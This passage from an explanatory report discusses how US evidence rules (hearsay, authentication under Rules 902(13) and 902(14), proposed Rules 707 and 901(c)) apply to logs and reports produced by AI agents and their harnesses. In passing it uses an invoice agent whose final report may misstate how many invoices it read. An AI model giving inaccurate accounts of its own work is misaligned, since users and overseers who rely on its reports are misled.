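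Logs that a harness creates automatically for every run fit the requirements about timing and routine well, but a report that the operator orders after a complaint fits them badly, much like the railroad's statement in *Palmer v. Hoffman*.

The requirement of "someone with knowledge" is harder to apply, because no person wrote most of the entries. But the hearsay rule covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay. By that reasoning, a delivery time from the mail gateway is not hearsay either, but the bookkeeper's email complaining about a wrong total could be.

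A model's reasoning text and final report are harder to classify because they read like a person's statements. The committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

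Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes the opposite, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Extending the definition would close this gap, and the existing hearsay exceptions would still let in some AI statements. A court might then exclude the invoice agent's final report as proof that it had read twelve invoices but admit it as proof of what the agent told the user.

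The party offering a log must also show that it is authentic. Two rules in force since December 2017 let a qualified person do this with a written certification, provided the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge it:

- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. The certification must show that the system produces an accurate result. Someone who knows that SWE-agent discards some of a model's replies could hardly certify its log as a full account of what the model proposed.
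- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. An examiner typically calculates the hash of the original and of the copy and certifies that they match. This shows that the copy is exact, but not that the original was unchanged when the examiner arrived. A checkpoint from the time of the run can help fill that gap.

Neither certification establishes that the contents are true. Furman quotes the official note to Rule 902(13), which states that a certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

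Proposed Rule 707 would set a reliability standard for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show, ordinarily through an expert, that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A record that an email went out at a certain time probably wouldn't fall under the rule, but an AI auditor's conclusion about why the agent sent it might. Under the draft note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

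The rule is still a draft. The committee published a version in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 16, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On May 7 the committee revised the text but decided to consult technology experts before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

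The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for evidence, including text, that may have been fabricated with generative AI. A challenger would first have to present evidence of fabrication, and the party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of warning signs, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the evidence. An operator with outside checkpoints and a gateway's delivery log would probably answer such a challenge better than one with only a text file on its own server.
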